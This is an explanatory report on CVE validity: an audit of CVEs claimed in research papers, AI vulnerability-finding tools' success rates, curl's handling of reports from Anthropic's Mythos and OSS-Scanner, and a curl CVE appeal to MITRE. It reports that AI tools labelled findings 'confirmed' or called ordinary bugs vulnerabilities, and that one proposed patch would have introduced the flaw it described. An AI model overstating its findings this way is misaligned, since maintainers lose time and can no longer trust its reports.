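Maintainers had fixed or confirmed 1,189 of the 1,803 CVEs, or 66 per cent. The paper's abstract reports that maintainers had either disputed or not publicly confirmed the other 34 per cent. Only 52 of these 614 CVEs met with open disagreement. The 614 also include every reserved and unsupported entry, so the 34 per cent is not the share of claims that were doubtful.

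Reserved records are empty, so it seems reasonable to leave them out, which raises agreement to 1,189 out of 1,529, or about 78 per cent. Many of the reserved entries were probably recent, since three papers from 2024 account for 111 of them. But 99 belonged to bugs from before 2024, and there is little reason to withhold the details of those once a paper has described the flaw.

Agreement is 96 per cent among the CVEs on which maintainers took a clear position. This figure is too high because maintainers who think a report is worthless can ignore it, and their opinion is then not counted.

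Schloegel and colleagues also give a narrower estimate, calling 13 per cent of the CVEs potentially problematic. This group consists of entries without information and those that maintainers ignored or opposed. Even this estimate may be high, since the researchers found no outcome for 161 of the 239 entries. The 78 per cent is probably the most useful single figure for judging whether maintainers agreed with a public CVE in a paper.

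All of these calculations exclude another 981 CVEs that 57 papers report only as totals, without CVE numbers, so outsiders cannot look them up. Adding them to the original 1,803 would reduce the share with visible agreement to 43 per cent.

### Who issued the number

The next table groups the 1,529 public CVEs by the body that issued them. Snyk is a security company, Red Hat sells a version of Linux, and VulDB runs a vulnerability database. Like MITRE, all three are outside CNAs.

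| Issued by | Fixed or confirmed | Unsupported | No information | Ignored | Opposed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE | 408 | 19 | 142 | 21 | 36 | 626 |
| Snyk | 72 | 51 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 133 |
| Red Hat | 68 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 74 |
| VulDB | 0 | 31 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 43 |
| Other outside CNAs | 142 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 148 |
| Projects and vendors, for their own code | 499 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 505 |

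Outside CNAs issued all 26 of the ignored CVEs and 49 of the 52 opposed ones. ARM, Zephyr and Android each issued one of the other three for their own code and later withdrew it. Agreement is 99 per cent for projects and vendors that assign CVEs for their own code, and 67 per cent for outside CNAs.

The way CVEs are issued almost guarantees the 99 per cent figure. A vendor that rejects a report does not issue a CVE number for it, so the rejected report never enters the audit. An outside CNA may issue a number against the maintainers' wishes, which makes the disagreement visible. The comparison therefore doesn't show that vendors judge reports well, or that researchers send them better ones. Some survey participants complained that vendors are reluctant to issue CVEs, and one described a vendor that refused because it could not or would not fix the bug.

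Outside CNAs also differ greatly from one another. None of VulDB's 43 CVEs had visible agreement, while 142 of the 148 in the "other" group did. That group includes GitHub, and maintainers often request CVE numbers from GitHub themselves, which may explain much of the difference. MITRE accounts for most of the entries without information. It publishes a record if the flaw has a public description, and it does not require a link to the vendor's response.

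### Fixes that did not mean agreement

Almost all the agreement in the audit takes the form of a fix, and a fix can leave part of the researcher's claim unsettled.

CVE-2020-20665 began as a public bug report. The reporter pasted the output of LeakSanitizer, a tool that detects memory a program never releases, and wrote that the leak looked like a double free, which is a more dangerous error. The maintainer fixed the leak but disagreed about the double free. Although the reporter had not discussed security or called the bug a vulnerability, the bug got a CVE number and a paper listed it among its results. In the code history, the fix looks as if the maintainer accepted the whole claim.

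The maintainer who fixed CVE-2021-29060 accepted that it was a vulnerability, though one of low severity, and objected only to assigning it a CVE. Crafted text could make a parsing library spend a very long time matching a pattern, a weakness known as ReDoS. After the researchers reported it privately, the maintainer fixed it, thanked them, and wrote in the patch that a "CVE will not be assigned for this vulnerability". Someone obtained one anyway. The case is good evidence that the researchers' method found a real flaw, but it also shows that the existence of a CVE doesn't reliably indicate what a maintainer wanted.

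Other fixes may have been accidental. One paper claimed 18 CVEs, and maintainers had fixed six of them and opposed six. For two of the fixed ones, a maintainer pointed to an earlier change with a comment such as "I think this was fixed by". The flaw was gone, but perhaps nobody had judged the report. For the other four, the developers thanked the reporter and mentioned the report in the change. An evaluator can check for such a link, and it makes a fix much stronger evidence.

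Schloegel and colleagues also found cases where several CVEs covered essentially one bug, for instance when a single code change stopped two different inputs from crashing a program. They counted each CVE as fixed unless the maintainers had objected, so the 1,135 fixed CVEs represent fewer than 1,135 bugs. Mozilla, by contrast, puts dozens of its own findings under one CVE, which makes its CVE count lower than its number of bugs.

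These examples do not support an estimate of how many fixes came without agreement. The team's overall impression was that relatively few CVEs were questionable and that some papers were clear outliers.

### Why an earlier study found only 43 per cent

Moritz Schloegel had already led a smaller count of this kind, *SoK* (Schloegel, Bars and colleagues, 2024), which reviewed 150 papers on fuzzing. Of these, 59 claimed CVEs, and the team traced the 339 CVEs in 35 of those papers, picked at random. Developers had acknowledged 145 of the CVEs, or 43 per cent, and had fixed all but two of those. Another 88 were reserved, maintainers had ignored 69, and the team counted 37 as invalid.

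The two studies share 98 CVEs, and their labels differ for only six of them. Both found that maintainers had fixed 76 of the 98, or 78 per cent. Maintainers had fixed only about 28 per cent of the 241 CVEs that appear only in the earlier study. The gap therefore comes mostly from which papers each team examined and much less from how it judged the maintainers' replies.

The earlier study included papers from 2018 and 2019 and from three software engineering conferences. Three papers account for 54 of the ignored CVEs that fall outside the later audit. Without those 54, the earlier study's 43 per cent would be 51 per cent. The earlier study also counted 18 duplicates as invalid, while the later audit counted a duplicate as fixed if a fix existed. Fuzzing itself does not seem to explain the earlier study's lower figure, because in the later audit maintainers had fixed or confirmed 69 per cent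 of the CVEs from fuzzing papers, slightly more than the 66 per cent for all papers.

The earlier study is more informative about why maintainers stay silent. Schloegel and colleagues noticed that maintainers tended to ignore memory leaks in programs such as assemblers, which run briefly on a programmer's own machine and are not exposed to attackers. These maintainers may have looked at the report and decided it was just a bug. Other reports went to projects that had little capacity to respond. The bug tracker of mjs, a small JavaScript engine, was full of similar fuzzing reports, and the project had not been updated for two years. One paper had obtained six CVE numbers for a single mjs bug that the maintainers never acknowledged, so that bug counts six times.

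### What the audit assumes about maintainers

The audit measures maintainers' agreement with the CVEs, which shows whether the vulnerabilities are real only if the maintainers are right. Schloegel and colleagues treat maintainers as the authority, so they did not assess whether each CVE was reasonable. They did consider some CVEs questionable even though no maintainer had objected.

The audit therefore cannot measure the sensitivity or specificity of maintainers' judgements, which would require an independent examination of the flaws. Even if maintainers were wrong about all 52 CVEs they opposed, the share of claims that hold up would rise only from 66 to 69 per cent. Mistaken agreement could change the share more, lowering it to 59 per cent if one in ten of the fixed or confirmed CVEs described no vulnerability. The audit misses false rejections by vendors that issue their own CVE numbers,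 because those reports have no CVE.

### Reading the tallies of AI tools

Papers about AI tools usually sort their findings into reported, confirmed and fixed, which is fewer groups than the audit used. *KNighter* (2025) describes a system in which a language model uses past fixes to the Linux kernel to write small programs that search for similar mistakes. These programs found 92 new bugs, of which developers had confirmed 77 and fixed 57. The paper lists the 15 unconfirmed bugs (the total minus the confirmed ones) as pending and has no category for bugs that developers rejected.

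Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AnyPoC*, used one AI system to propose bugs in twelve large projects, including Firefox, OpenSSL and FFmpeg, and another to write and run a proof of concept for each. Of the resulting 121 bugs, developers confirmed 108 and the other 13 were pending. Developers fixed 92. The results table leaves out two more reports, mentioned in the text, that developers classified as intended behaviour.

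*OSS-CRS* (2026) presents a framework that takes AI systems from a US government security competition and runs them on real projects. Of ten findings, maintainers had fixed three and confirmed a fourth, but had not yet responded to the other six.

For *Copilot or Culprit?*, Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) sent 53 reports of bugs that AI had found through fuzzing. They give the share that maintainers judged valid both as 70 per cent of all the reports and as 95 per cent of those with a clear verdict. The next table shows the same two percentages, calculated for the other papers, and adds back the two reports missing from the *AnyPoC* table.

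| Work | Findings | Confirmed or fixed | Refused | No verdict | Agreement, all findings | Agreement, clear verdicts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *KNighter* | 92 | 77 | Not listed | Up to 15 | 84% | Unknown |
| Zhao and colleagues | 123 | 108 | 2 | 13 | 88% | 98% |
| *OSS-CRS* | 10 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 40% | 100% |
| Liu and colleagues | 53 | 37 | 2 | 14 | 70% | 95% |

The last column barely distinguishes a tool with 108 confirmations from one with four. Like the audit's 96 per cent, it leaves out unanswered reports. The choice of column can also change how a tool is classified. In *SoK*, a survey of AI vulnerability research, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) count a finding as correct if the maintainer, the vendor or an independent check confirms it. They set expert performance at about nine correct results in ten where nobody has published a success rate for human experts. The 53 reports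 from Liu and colleagues would reach that level in one column and clearly miss it in the other.

High rates also depend on people screening reports before maintainers see them. The *AnyPoC* campaign started with roughly 2,700 candidate reports, which three of the authors reduced to the final set with the tool's help. Confirmed bugs are 4 per cent of the candidates. In one part of the *KNighter* evaluation, 90 reports passed the system's automatic filter, and the researchers judged 61 of them to be real. This screening is good practice because it saves maintainers from reading the rest, but it also means that the tallies reflect the combined work of a tool and its authors.

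Maintainers accept a much smaller share of reports from the general public. Liu and colleagues examined 120,918 public bug reports from 101 projects, using language models to label them and people to settle cases where two models disagreed. AI had discovered the bugs in 396 of the reports. Maintainers accepted about 101 of those as valid and rejected about 48, which left 247 without a clear verdict. They therefore accepted 26 per cent of the 396, or 68 per cent of those with a clear verdict. Even among the 160 that were closed within 90 days, 96 had no clear verdict.

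The AI tallies don't show that AI tools do better than the audit's 66 per cent, because the audit counted CVEs, while most of the AI papers' confirmations concern bugs of any kind. Zhao and colleagues report two CVEs among their 121 bugs. The *KNighter* bugs received 16 CVEs from the Linux kernel project, which issues its own CVE numbers and gives them out freely. The AI papers' targets, such as Firefox, OpenSSL and the Linux kernel, also have active developers, whereas the audit included CVEs in unsupported software, about two thirds of them from two papers.

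A confirmed bug also doesn't mean that the AI system explained it correctly. Liu and colleagues found that in reports maintainers accepted as valid, the maintainers had rejected or corrected about a third of the technical claims and a third of the proposed fixes. CVE-2020-20665 would fit this pattern, with a real leak and a mistaken diagnosis. The 46 *AnyPoC* proofs of concept that projects adopted as regression tests are stronger evidence. Developers run regression tests to check that an old bug has not returned, and a project has little reason to keep one unless it shows a fault that the developers want to prevent.

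Schloegel and colleagues suggest that papers could name the CNA behind each CVE and say who requested it. They also suggest that the reviewers who check a paper's code and data should verify its CVEs. A public list linking to every report from an AI tool, including the refused ones, would let readers apply the audit's seven labels themselves and see whether a "pending" bug was reported a week ago or has gone unanswered for a year.

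## curl: one batch of reports, two very different success rates

curl, the data-transfer program and library, already keeps something close to such a list. Its maintainers publish every vulnerability report once they have dealt with it, including those they reject, and lead developer Daniel Stenberg writes about the results in detail. In 2026 they judged two batches of findings from Anthropic's AI tools. In the larger batch, they confirmed a vulnerability in 11 per cent of the reports and found a real problem in 91 per cent.

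### Five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in May

Anthropic had offered some open-source projects access to Mythos Preview, the model that Mozilla used on Firefox. Stenberg accepted, but the access was slow to arrive, and someone who already had the model ran it on curl instead. The report reached the project on 6 May. It covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" security vulnerabilities.

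In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg writes that the security team spent several hours on the five findings, confirmed one as a low-severity vulnerability, and called another just a bug. The other three were false positives, because curl's documentation already described the shortcomings the model had pointed out.

"Confirmed" meant that the model had checked its own findings. Several AI agents had read files in parallel, and the main session had then reread the source code behind each suspected flaw. Rereading the code can catch a misread line, but it is less useful for catching a mistake about what curl guarantees to the programs that use it, because those guarantees are in the documentation. A proof of concept would not have exposed this kind of mistake either, because documented behaviour is easy to reproduce.

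The same report described about twenty bugs that the model did not class as vulnerabilities, and Stenberg saw barely any false positives among them. The model therefore usually found real faults, but it was usually wrong when it called one a vulnerability.

The one-in-five rate is based on only five findings, though, so if the team had changed its mind about one, the rate would have been zero or 40 per cent. curl's maintainers do change their minds. In the 18 April issue of *Daniel's week*, a weekly email, Stenberg reports confirming a vulnerability that Friday afternoon and then retracting it as "just a bug".

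Mythos also analyzed curl after other AI tools, including AISLE's and OpenAI's Codex Security, had led to 200 to 300 fixes over the previous eight to ten months. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos was much better than these tools, and concluded that the excitement about it was mainly marketing. But he acknowledges that the earlier tools had more bugs to find, and easier ones. Mythos's low yield therefore doesn't tell us much about which tool is best.

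### Forty-five more in November

Anthropic's OSS-Scanner service scans open-source projects that enrol in it. A curl maintainer enrolled the project in late October 2026, and on 5 November an automated email announced 45 security vulnerabilities. The scanner rated one Medium and 44 Low, and listed another 23 findings separately as ordinary bugs. The findings came with programs or scripts to reproduce them, and many included a suggested patch.

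Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' initial verdicts on the 45, which they reached within two weeks.

| curl's verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 | 11.1% |
| Just a bug | 36 | 80.0% |
| Not even a bug | 3 | 6.7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2.2% |

The scanner succeeded 5 times out of 45 (11.1 per cent) if only confirmed vulnerabilities count. Including the 36 bugs, which were also real problems, raises the rate to 41 out of 45 (91.1 per cent).

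The two figures measure different abilities. In 91.1 per cent of its reports, the scanner correctly identified something in curl's code that the developers would want to change. That is about one false alarm in every eleven reports, which is very good for a tool that reads this much code. When the scanner claimed that a problem endangered users, curl's maintainers agreed only 11.1 per cent of the time. Judging danger correctly requires knowing which attackers curl defends against and something about how people use it. Stenberg concludes that the reports are of high quality but label far too many bugs as vulnerabilities.

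The lower figure is a fair test of the scanner's claims because OSS-Scanner sorted its findings before sending them and classified these 45 as vulnerabilities. Most of Anthropic's first Firefox reports also turned out to be ordinary bugs, but Mozilla had asked for crashes of unknown importance.

Stenberg writes that the maintainers had not yet analysed the 23 findings that the scanner classed as ordinary bugs, so his account doesn't show whether the sorting was useful. If they confirmed vulnerabilities among these findings at the same rate, they would find two or three, and the scanner's labels would be worthless. If they found none, the labels would carry at least some information.

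The higher figure also has a weakness, because some of the bugs it counts may never matter to anyone. Users usually report a bug because it got in their way, but no user had ever run into most of the scanner's bugs. By 18 November the maintainers had dealt with 30 of the 41 real problems, but curl's policy is to fix every known bug, so those fixes don't show which problems were dangerous.

One of the four false alarms could have done harm. The scanner's proposed fix would have replaced curl's correct behaviour with inferior behaviour, introducing the vulnerability the report described. If a tired maintainer had merged it as a precaution, curl would have become less secure, and the change would have counted as an accepted fix in the scanner's record.

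Neither rate reflects how serious the findings are. In September, before curl enrolled, Luna Tong of Anthropic used the same scanner to find a use-after-free in how curl uploads data. A malicious server could exploit it to run its own code on the user's machine, although many conditions had to hold and a crash was more likely. The security team confirmed the flaw within hours, rated it High, and brought the next release forward by two weeks. It was only the third High-severity flaw curl had published since 2021. Adding it to the November batch would raise the confirmation rate only from 11 to 13 per cent, but it probably mattered more to users than the other 45 findings combined.

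The rates also don't count the vulnerabilities a tool misses. Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, quotes a 24 August post by Stenberg saying that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that Codex Security showed an empty list. A day later AISLE had filed 29 reports, six of which became CVEs. Tong reported the High flaw three weeks after that. Fort is advertising AISLE's product, but the sequence shows that an empty list from a capable model is poor evidence that the code is free of vulnerabilities.

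### The false reports of 2025 and the accurate ones of 2026

The 11 per cent can be compared with the usual confirmation rate in curl's bug bounty, which paid people for reporting real vulnerabilities from 2019 to January 2026. Stenberg, posting as bagder, gave totals for its first six years. Of 520 reports, 78 (15 per cent) described confirmed vulnerabilities and 104 described bugs that were not vulnerabilities. The team had marked 11 as "AI slop", meaning worthless text from a language model, and the rest were not applicable for other reasons.

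*Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) reports that the confirmation rate then fell, and that by early July 2025 only about 5 per cent of that year's reports had turned out to be genuine. About 20 per cent were AI slop, and the team also received more poor reports that people had written, or that it could not prove were a machine's work. Each report occupied three or four members of the seven-person security team for between half an hour and three hours each. At a 5 per cent confirmation rate, that is 30 to 240 person-hours for each real vulnerability, compared with 10 to 80 at 15 per cent.

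AI tools were already finding real flaws by the end of that year. The December 2025 issue of *Daniel's week* mentions six reports in a week, two of them clearly slop. But researchers had used AI to find all three vulnerabilities that curl was about to announce.

curl ended the bounty on 1 February 2026, hoping to remove the incentive to send rubbish, and moved its security reports from HackerOne, a commercial reporting platform, to GitHub. Fewer reports arrived at first, though *Daniel's week* for 12 February notes that slop had already reached the new inbox. Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, calls the change of platform a mistake. curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards.

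From then on the reports were much better. In April, *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) put the confirmation rate at 15 to 16 per cent, slightly above the rate before AI reports became common. Reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. Nearly every one showed signs of AI use, and slop was no longer a problem.

It is hard to say how much the end of the bounty contributed to this. When someone asked what curl had changed, Stenberg, again as bagder, answered that the tooling had changed and curl had not. The timing somewhat supports him, since slop was still arriving in February, after the bounty had ended. But one month is a short test, and people who sent reports only for money may have taken a while to stop. Better models and the loss of the reward probably both raised the rate.

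The next table shows a larger change than the recovery to 15 per cent, because it also counts the reports that curl called just a bug. Its second row is approximate because the 2026 figure combines Stenberg's confirmation rate from April with the average share of bugs given in November.

| Reports | Confirmed vulnerability | Just a bug | Any real problem | Vulnerabilities as a share of real problems |
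|---|---|---|---|---|
| First six years of the bounty | 15% | 20% | 35% | 43% |
| 2026, before the OSS-Scanner batch | 15–16% | about 43% | about 58% | about 26% |
| OSS-Scanner, November 2026 | 11% | 80% | 91% | 12% |

The share of security reports that described a real problem rose from about a third in the bounty years to well over half in 2026. The confirmation rate (the first column of figures) barely moved because curl considered a growing share of those problems not to be vulnerabilities.

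The last column falls from 43 per cent to 12 per cent. AI tools may be causing this by reporting every small defect as a security flaw. Stenberg thinks the tools are still bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability, and says human reporters are too. Another possible cause is that the maintainers have become stricter.

### A higher bar for low severity

Stenberg says the project has decided to gradually raise the requirements for a Low severity rating, and that it now more often decides a far-fetched problem is not a vulnerability. In October, Stenberg (2026) had announced in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that he personally aimed to refuse more reports because the problems do not hurt any users or existing applications.

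The curl project was moving the threshold between a Low-severity vulnerability and no vulnerability, which affects nearly all of its confirmations. In May, Stenberg noted in *The pressure* (2026) that every vulnerability found in curl in the last few years had been Low or Medium. The one vulnerability curl accepted from the Mythos scan was a Low, and so were all five from OSS-Scanner. The scanner had rated 44 of its 45 findings at the lowest level, so most of the disagreement was about whether a minor problem counted as a vulnerability at all.

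The earlier figures give a rough estimate of how much this could matter. Before the November batch, about 26 per cent of the real problems that people reported in 2026 were vulnerabilities. If the maintainers had confirmed the same share of OSS-Scanner's 41 real problems, they would have accepted about eleven instead of five, for a success rate of 24 per cent instead of 11. Some of the difference must come from the stricter standard and some from the scanner's tendency to report ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities, but the totals cannot separate the two. Separating them would require judging the same findings again by the old standard.

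Rates from different months are therefore not comparable, even though the same people judged the reports. The drop from the Mythos scan's 20 per cent in May to OSS-Scanner's 11 per cent in November does not show that Anthropic's tools got worse, nor does AISLE's 6 out of 29 in August (about 21 per cent) show that its tool is twice as accurate as OSS-Scanner. AISLE's findings also had a team of skilled people behind them, according to *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026), whereas OSS-Scanner's arrived in an automated email.

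Even batches from neighbouring months can contain different kinds of claims. In the 12 June issue of *Daniel's week*, Stenberg describes a list of 22 issues from an engineer at the security company Trail of Bits, who was working with OpenAI. curl treated one of them, or 5 per cent, as a vulnerability. But the list covered issues of varying severity, and some led curl to fix bugs or clarify its documentation.

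The standard could keep shifting even if the maintainers never decide to change it again. When they choose a severity, they often look back at how they judged recent cases. If more of those cases were refusals, they will have more precedents for refusing a borderline report than they would have had a year earlier.

### What pushes a verdict each way

Much of the pressure to reject reports comes from the workload. By May curl was receiving more than one security report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and Stenberg was spending almost every day on them. Somebody has to verify each claim and judge its importance. If it is a vulnerability, they also have to work out when the flaw entered the code, write a detailed advisory and agree on the text with the reporter. The maintainers were so tired that they stopped taking vulnerability reports for all of July.

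Classifying a problem as just a bug saves maintainers much of this work. They still have to fix it, but they do not have to write an advisory or publish a CVE record. OpenSSL's engineers may find it easier to accept a doubtful report than to disprove it. curl's maintainers can now refuse a report because its scenario is far-fetched, so they often find it easier to classify a minor flaw as a bug than as a vulnerability.

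The other argument for refusing is that every CVE makes work for users. Stenberg estimates that curl's library has around thirty billion installations. In *a CVE dispute* (2026), Stenberg points out that security teams around the world have to assess each flaw and update their software. The curl project doesn't do that work, so it could ignore the burden if it cared only about its own reputation for openness. Many recent reports depend on strange sequences of options that no real program is likely to use. Stenberg thinks a CVE for one of those would protect nobody, yet all those teams would still have to respond to it.

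This argument is reasonable, but it relies on knowing what real programs do. In the same post, Stenberg writes that the project does not know how people use curl and so cannot take this into account when it sets a severity. Some company's product may use a combination of options that looks absurd to the maintainers. Rejecting a report because nobody would use curl that way is therefore less reliable than rejecting it because the code does not behave as the reporter says.

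The CVE system discourages curl's maintainers from refusing reports. A reporter who disagrees with a refusal can appeal, as one did in 2026 over a hostname with a leading dot. The maintainers discussed dismissing every Low report but decided against it because, as Stenberg explains, someone else will assign a CVE to an actual vulnerability if curl doesn't. They also feel responsible for their users, and some of them sell support to companies that pay for secure releases.

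The possibility of an appeal protects good reports better than marginal ones. If a reporter can show a plausible attack, curl has to expect that an outside body would side with the reporter, so it would gain nothing by refusing the report. If the flaw needs five unlikely conditions, an appeal is less of a threat, but refusing the report saves curl just as much work. Its verdicts are therefore least trustworthy for low-severity flaws, which make up most AI findings.

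Little evidence suggests that dislike of AI companies influences the verdicts. Stenberg openly scorned the publicity for Mythos, but the team confirmed the High-severity flaw Anthropic reported within hours, and Stenberg praised the report. Stenberg has also rejected calls to ignore AI-written reports, arguing that refusing to fix a real flaw because an AI found it would betray curl's users.

### Verdicts that outsiders can check

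Since 26 October 2026, curl has had reporters file Low and Medium severity reports as ordinary GitHub issues, which anyone can read and comment on. Only High and Critical reports stay private on HackerOne until a fix is ready. The team could quickly tell that more than 90 per cent of recent years' reports were below High, so the public can now follow nearly all of curl's verdicts as the maintainers reach them.

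The maintainers mark each issue with a label.

| Label | Meaning | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| vuln:ASSESS | Someone claims or suspects a vulnerability | The maintainers decide whether it is one, and anyone may offer an opinion |
| vuln:NONE | No security risk, or one too small for a Low | The maintainers treat it as just a bug |
| vuln:LOW | Confirmed, low severity | They merge a fix, close the issue and prepare a CVE record and an advisory |
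| vuln:MEDIUM | Confirmed, medium severity | As for vuln:LOW |

Stenberg filed the 45 OSS-Scanner findings this way, one issue each, over several days to avoid overloading the team. An outsider who doubts the 11 per cent figure can open the 36 issues that curl classified as just bugs, run the programs that reproduce them, and read why the maintainers saw no danger. Anyone with a convincing argument can ask for a new assessment. A company that uses one of the option combinations thought to be unused can now say so in the issue before the next release.

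They can also compare the reasons with curl's written disclosure policy, which lists problems the project does not regard as vulnerabilities. The list includes small memory leaks and most cases where a program uses the library in an undocumented way. It also includes most crashes that a malicious server can cause, provided nothing worse happens, because such a server can already do similar harm by stalling. OpenSSL, by contrast, assigned a CVE in January to a flaw that only crashes programs.

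Before October, curl disclosed reports only after it had dealt with them, so outsiders could find an error afterward but could not easily prevent it. Stenberg hopes the public process will spread the work among more people and lead to better fixes, since researchers already use AI to search each new fix for omissions. But attackers can also read about a minor flaw somewhat earlier, while most users are still running the vulnerable version. Someone might also report a serious flaw publicly by mistake, though Stenberg says reporters almost never understate their findings.

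The vuln:NONE label does not distinguish real bugs from false alarms, so the labels are enough to calculate the 11 per cent, but calculating the 91 per cent requires reading the issues. CVE records appear only when curl ships the release that contains the fix, so a count from the CVE catalogue can be weeks behind the labels.

The meaning of "informative" on HackerOne changed on the same date. curl used to close reports as informative when they described bugs that were not vulnerabilities, such as the 104 from the bounty years. Now it also does so when it asks the reporter to file the report again on GitHub, where the maintainers may confirm it as a low- or medium-severity vulnerability. A researcher who compared HackerOne's totals from before and after 26 October would count some confirmed vulnerabilities as rejections.

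The public issues could also help measure how much stricter curl's standard has become. Independent engineers could take a random sample of the vulnerabilities curl rated Low in 2024 and 2025, remove the dates and old verdicts, and judge them alongside the November findings under the current policy. The stricter standard would explain much of OSS-Scanner's low success rate if many of the old Lows were judged to be just bugs, but over-reporting by the scanner would be the better explanation if nearly all of them remained Lows.

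## A curl report refused a CVE and appealed to MITRE

curl's maintainers publish the reports they refuse, so anyone can check their reasoning, but only the CVE Program can overrule them on whether a flaw gets a CVE number. In February 2026 they learned that a reporter had asked it to. This was the first appeal against curl since the project became its own CNA about two years earlier. By the time the appeal ended, Stenberg counted 57 vulnerabilities that curl had published in that role.

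### A hostname that starts with a dot

When a program connects to a secure website, the server presents a certificate that lists the names it may use. A wildcard certificate for *.example.com covers www.example.com, mail.example.com and any other name with one part in place of the asterisk. To check a name against the wildcard, curl compared everything from the first dot in the name onwards with the text after the asterisk. For www.example.com, both are ".example.com", so the certificate matches.

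The reporter pointed out that curl accepted the hostname ".example.com" as a match for a wildcard. The name's first dot is at position zero, according to the summary in Vulners' *curl*, so curl compared the whole name with the end of the wildcard. It should have refused the name because it has nothing in the asterisk's place.

By Stenberg's account, an attack needs all of these conditions:

- A program asks curl for https://.example.com/, because a user chose that odd name or because a malicious server redirected the program to it.
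- The computer finds an address for the name. DNS, the internet's directory of names, does not allow names that start with a dot, so the address has to come from somewhere else, such as the computer's own hosts file.
- curl uses Schannel or a member of the OpenSSL family for encryption.
- The impostor's server has a wildcard certificate for *.example.com.

The attacker could then send the program malicious data. But someone who can edit the hosts file and holds that certificate could already impersonate www.example.com without any bug in curl. The flaw only extends the attack to programs that use the dotted name, and there may not be any.

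curl's developers fixed the function on 8 December 2025 and added tests for this case. They then went on discussing whether it deserved a CVE, and eventually placed the flaw at a level they call "lower than LOW", for problems with a minuscule risk that they expect no user ever to meet.

An earlier, similar wildcard-matching bug in curl did receive a CVE, with a Low rating. *CVE-2023-28321* describes that bug as unlikely to become a problem, since the same organisation often controls both the hostnames and the certificates. However, it involved internationalised names, which DNS can look up, so an attack did not depend on the victim's hosts file. That is a sensible reason to treat the two bugs differently, although the maintainers have also become stricter about Low ratings since then.

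### MITRE's verdict

MITRE told curl about the appeal on 10 February 2026. Stenberg replied that the team had debated the issue and stood by its decision, and linked to the public discussion. MITRE asked for the team's reasons again on 28 May and 15 June, and each time received almost the same answer and the same link. On 24 June, 134 days after its first message, MITRE ruled that the flaw would not get a CVE.

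The ruling is only moderate support for curl's refusal. In its letter, MITRE quotes curl's argument that the attack requires a local attacker with privileges, and says it agrees after evaluating the evidence. It does not discuss the reporter's arguments or mention any test of the attack. Stenberg's own explanation is slightly less absolute than the argument MITRE accepted. He writes that getting an address for the name "mostly" requires a local attacker, and that dotted names might occur in a controlled internal network that doesn't rely on DNS. A reviewer could have tested the refusal by looking for such a network.

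It isn't known whether AI helped find this flaw. When someone asked whether the reporter was angry about an earlier report closed as AI slop, Stenberg, posting as bagder, said no. The team simply didn't think the flaw warranted a CVE.

### Who may decide

Organisations called Roots supervise groups of CNAs, and top-level Roots supervise the Roots. MITRE heard the appeal because it is a top-level Root. It is also a CNA of last resort, which can assign CVE numbers when the usual CNA does not.

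The CVE Program's current rules took effect two months after the curl ruling. They give the first opportunity to assign a CVE number to the CNA with the most appropriate responsibility for the product, often the product's developer. If that CNA doesn't assign one, the next step depends on why it didn't and on whether the flaw is already public.

| Is the flaw public? | What the first CNA does | What happens next |
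|---|---|---|
| No | Decides that there is no vulnerability | The requester must use the dispute procedure |
| No | Agrees that there is a vulnerability but chooses not to assign a number | A requester that is itself a suitable CNA may assign one, or ask a CNA of last resort to do it, without a dispute |
| Yes | Refuses, or does not respond within 72 hours | A Root must decide whether there is a vulnerability and, if so, direct another CNA to assign a number |

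The first two rows matter for a category like "lower than LOW". A project that calls a flaw harmless can make the other side prove its case, but calling the flaw a vulnerability too small to deserve a CVE concedes the main point. curl told MITRE that the bug was not a security vulnerability, but Stenberg describes the category in general as risks so small that a CVE would do more harm than good, which is closer to the second position.

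Under the rules, both sides should try to settle a disagreement before starting a formal dispute. In the original procedure (CVE Program, 2022), the objector sends written reasons to the CNA, which has three working days to acknowledge them and five more to decide, with extensions. An objector who loses can go to the Root, then the top-level Root, and finally the Council of Roots, which may decline to take the case. CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2025) reports that the programme revised this policy in July 2025, after many people complained that disputes felt like a "black box".

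Projects do not always win disputes over CVEs. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) describe an anonymized case in which a vendor's CNA initially saw no vulnerability. Another CNA appealed to MITRE on behalf of a researcher and eventually published a CVE record itself. Board members broadly agreed that clearer written reasons would probably prevent similar misunderstandings.

### "Disputed" and "rejected"

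A disputed CVE stays in the catalogue. Its record gets a "disputed" tag and an explanation of the disagreement. The CVE Program (2017) wrote that it does not determine which party is correct in such cases.

A rejected CVE is no longer a valid entry. The CNA may have decided there was no vulnerability, found a duplicate, merged two entries or never used the number. Rejection is therefore weak evidence that the report was wrong, unless the CNA gives that as the reason.

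Published CVE records are rarely disputed or rejected. Tod Beardsley, a member of the CVE Board, counted both outcomes in runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026). Of about 40,000 CVE records numbered for 2025, 120 carried the disputed tag in early January 2026. CNAs had rejected 1,648 numbers, but 1,545 of those had never been published. Eighteen records had gone from disputed to rejected, compared with 82 among the CVEs numbered for 2024.

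The tag probably understates how often maintainers object. It appears on about 0.3 per cent of the 2025 records, whereas the 52 opposed CVEs in the audit of research papers were 2.9 per cent of its sample. The comparison is rough because the two groups of CVEs differ. But an evaluator who assumes maintainers accept every untagged record will make some mistakes, because maintainers can't dispute a record they have never heard of.

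### CVEs issued over a project's objection

In autumn 2025 VulDB, one of the outside CNAs in the audit, issued four CVEs for Kamailio, a server program for internet phone calls. Johansson (2025) explains in *Questionable CVE's reported against dnsmasq* that Kamailio's developers learned of them from a public mailing list. They had taken an earlier email about the reports for spam because it was vague, did not name Kamailio and came from an unfamiliar server. When they looked at the reports, they could not download the configuration files needed to reproduce the problem. VulDB had also issued three CVEs for dnsmasq, a small network program common in home routers, and rejected all three after people objected.

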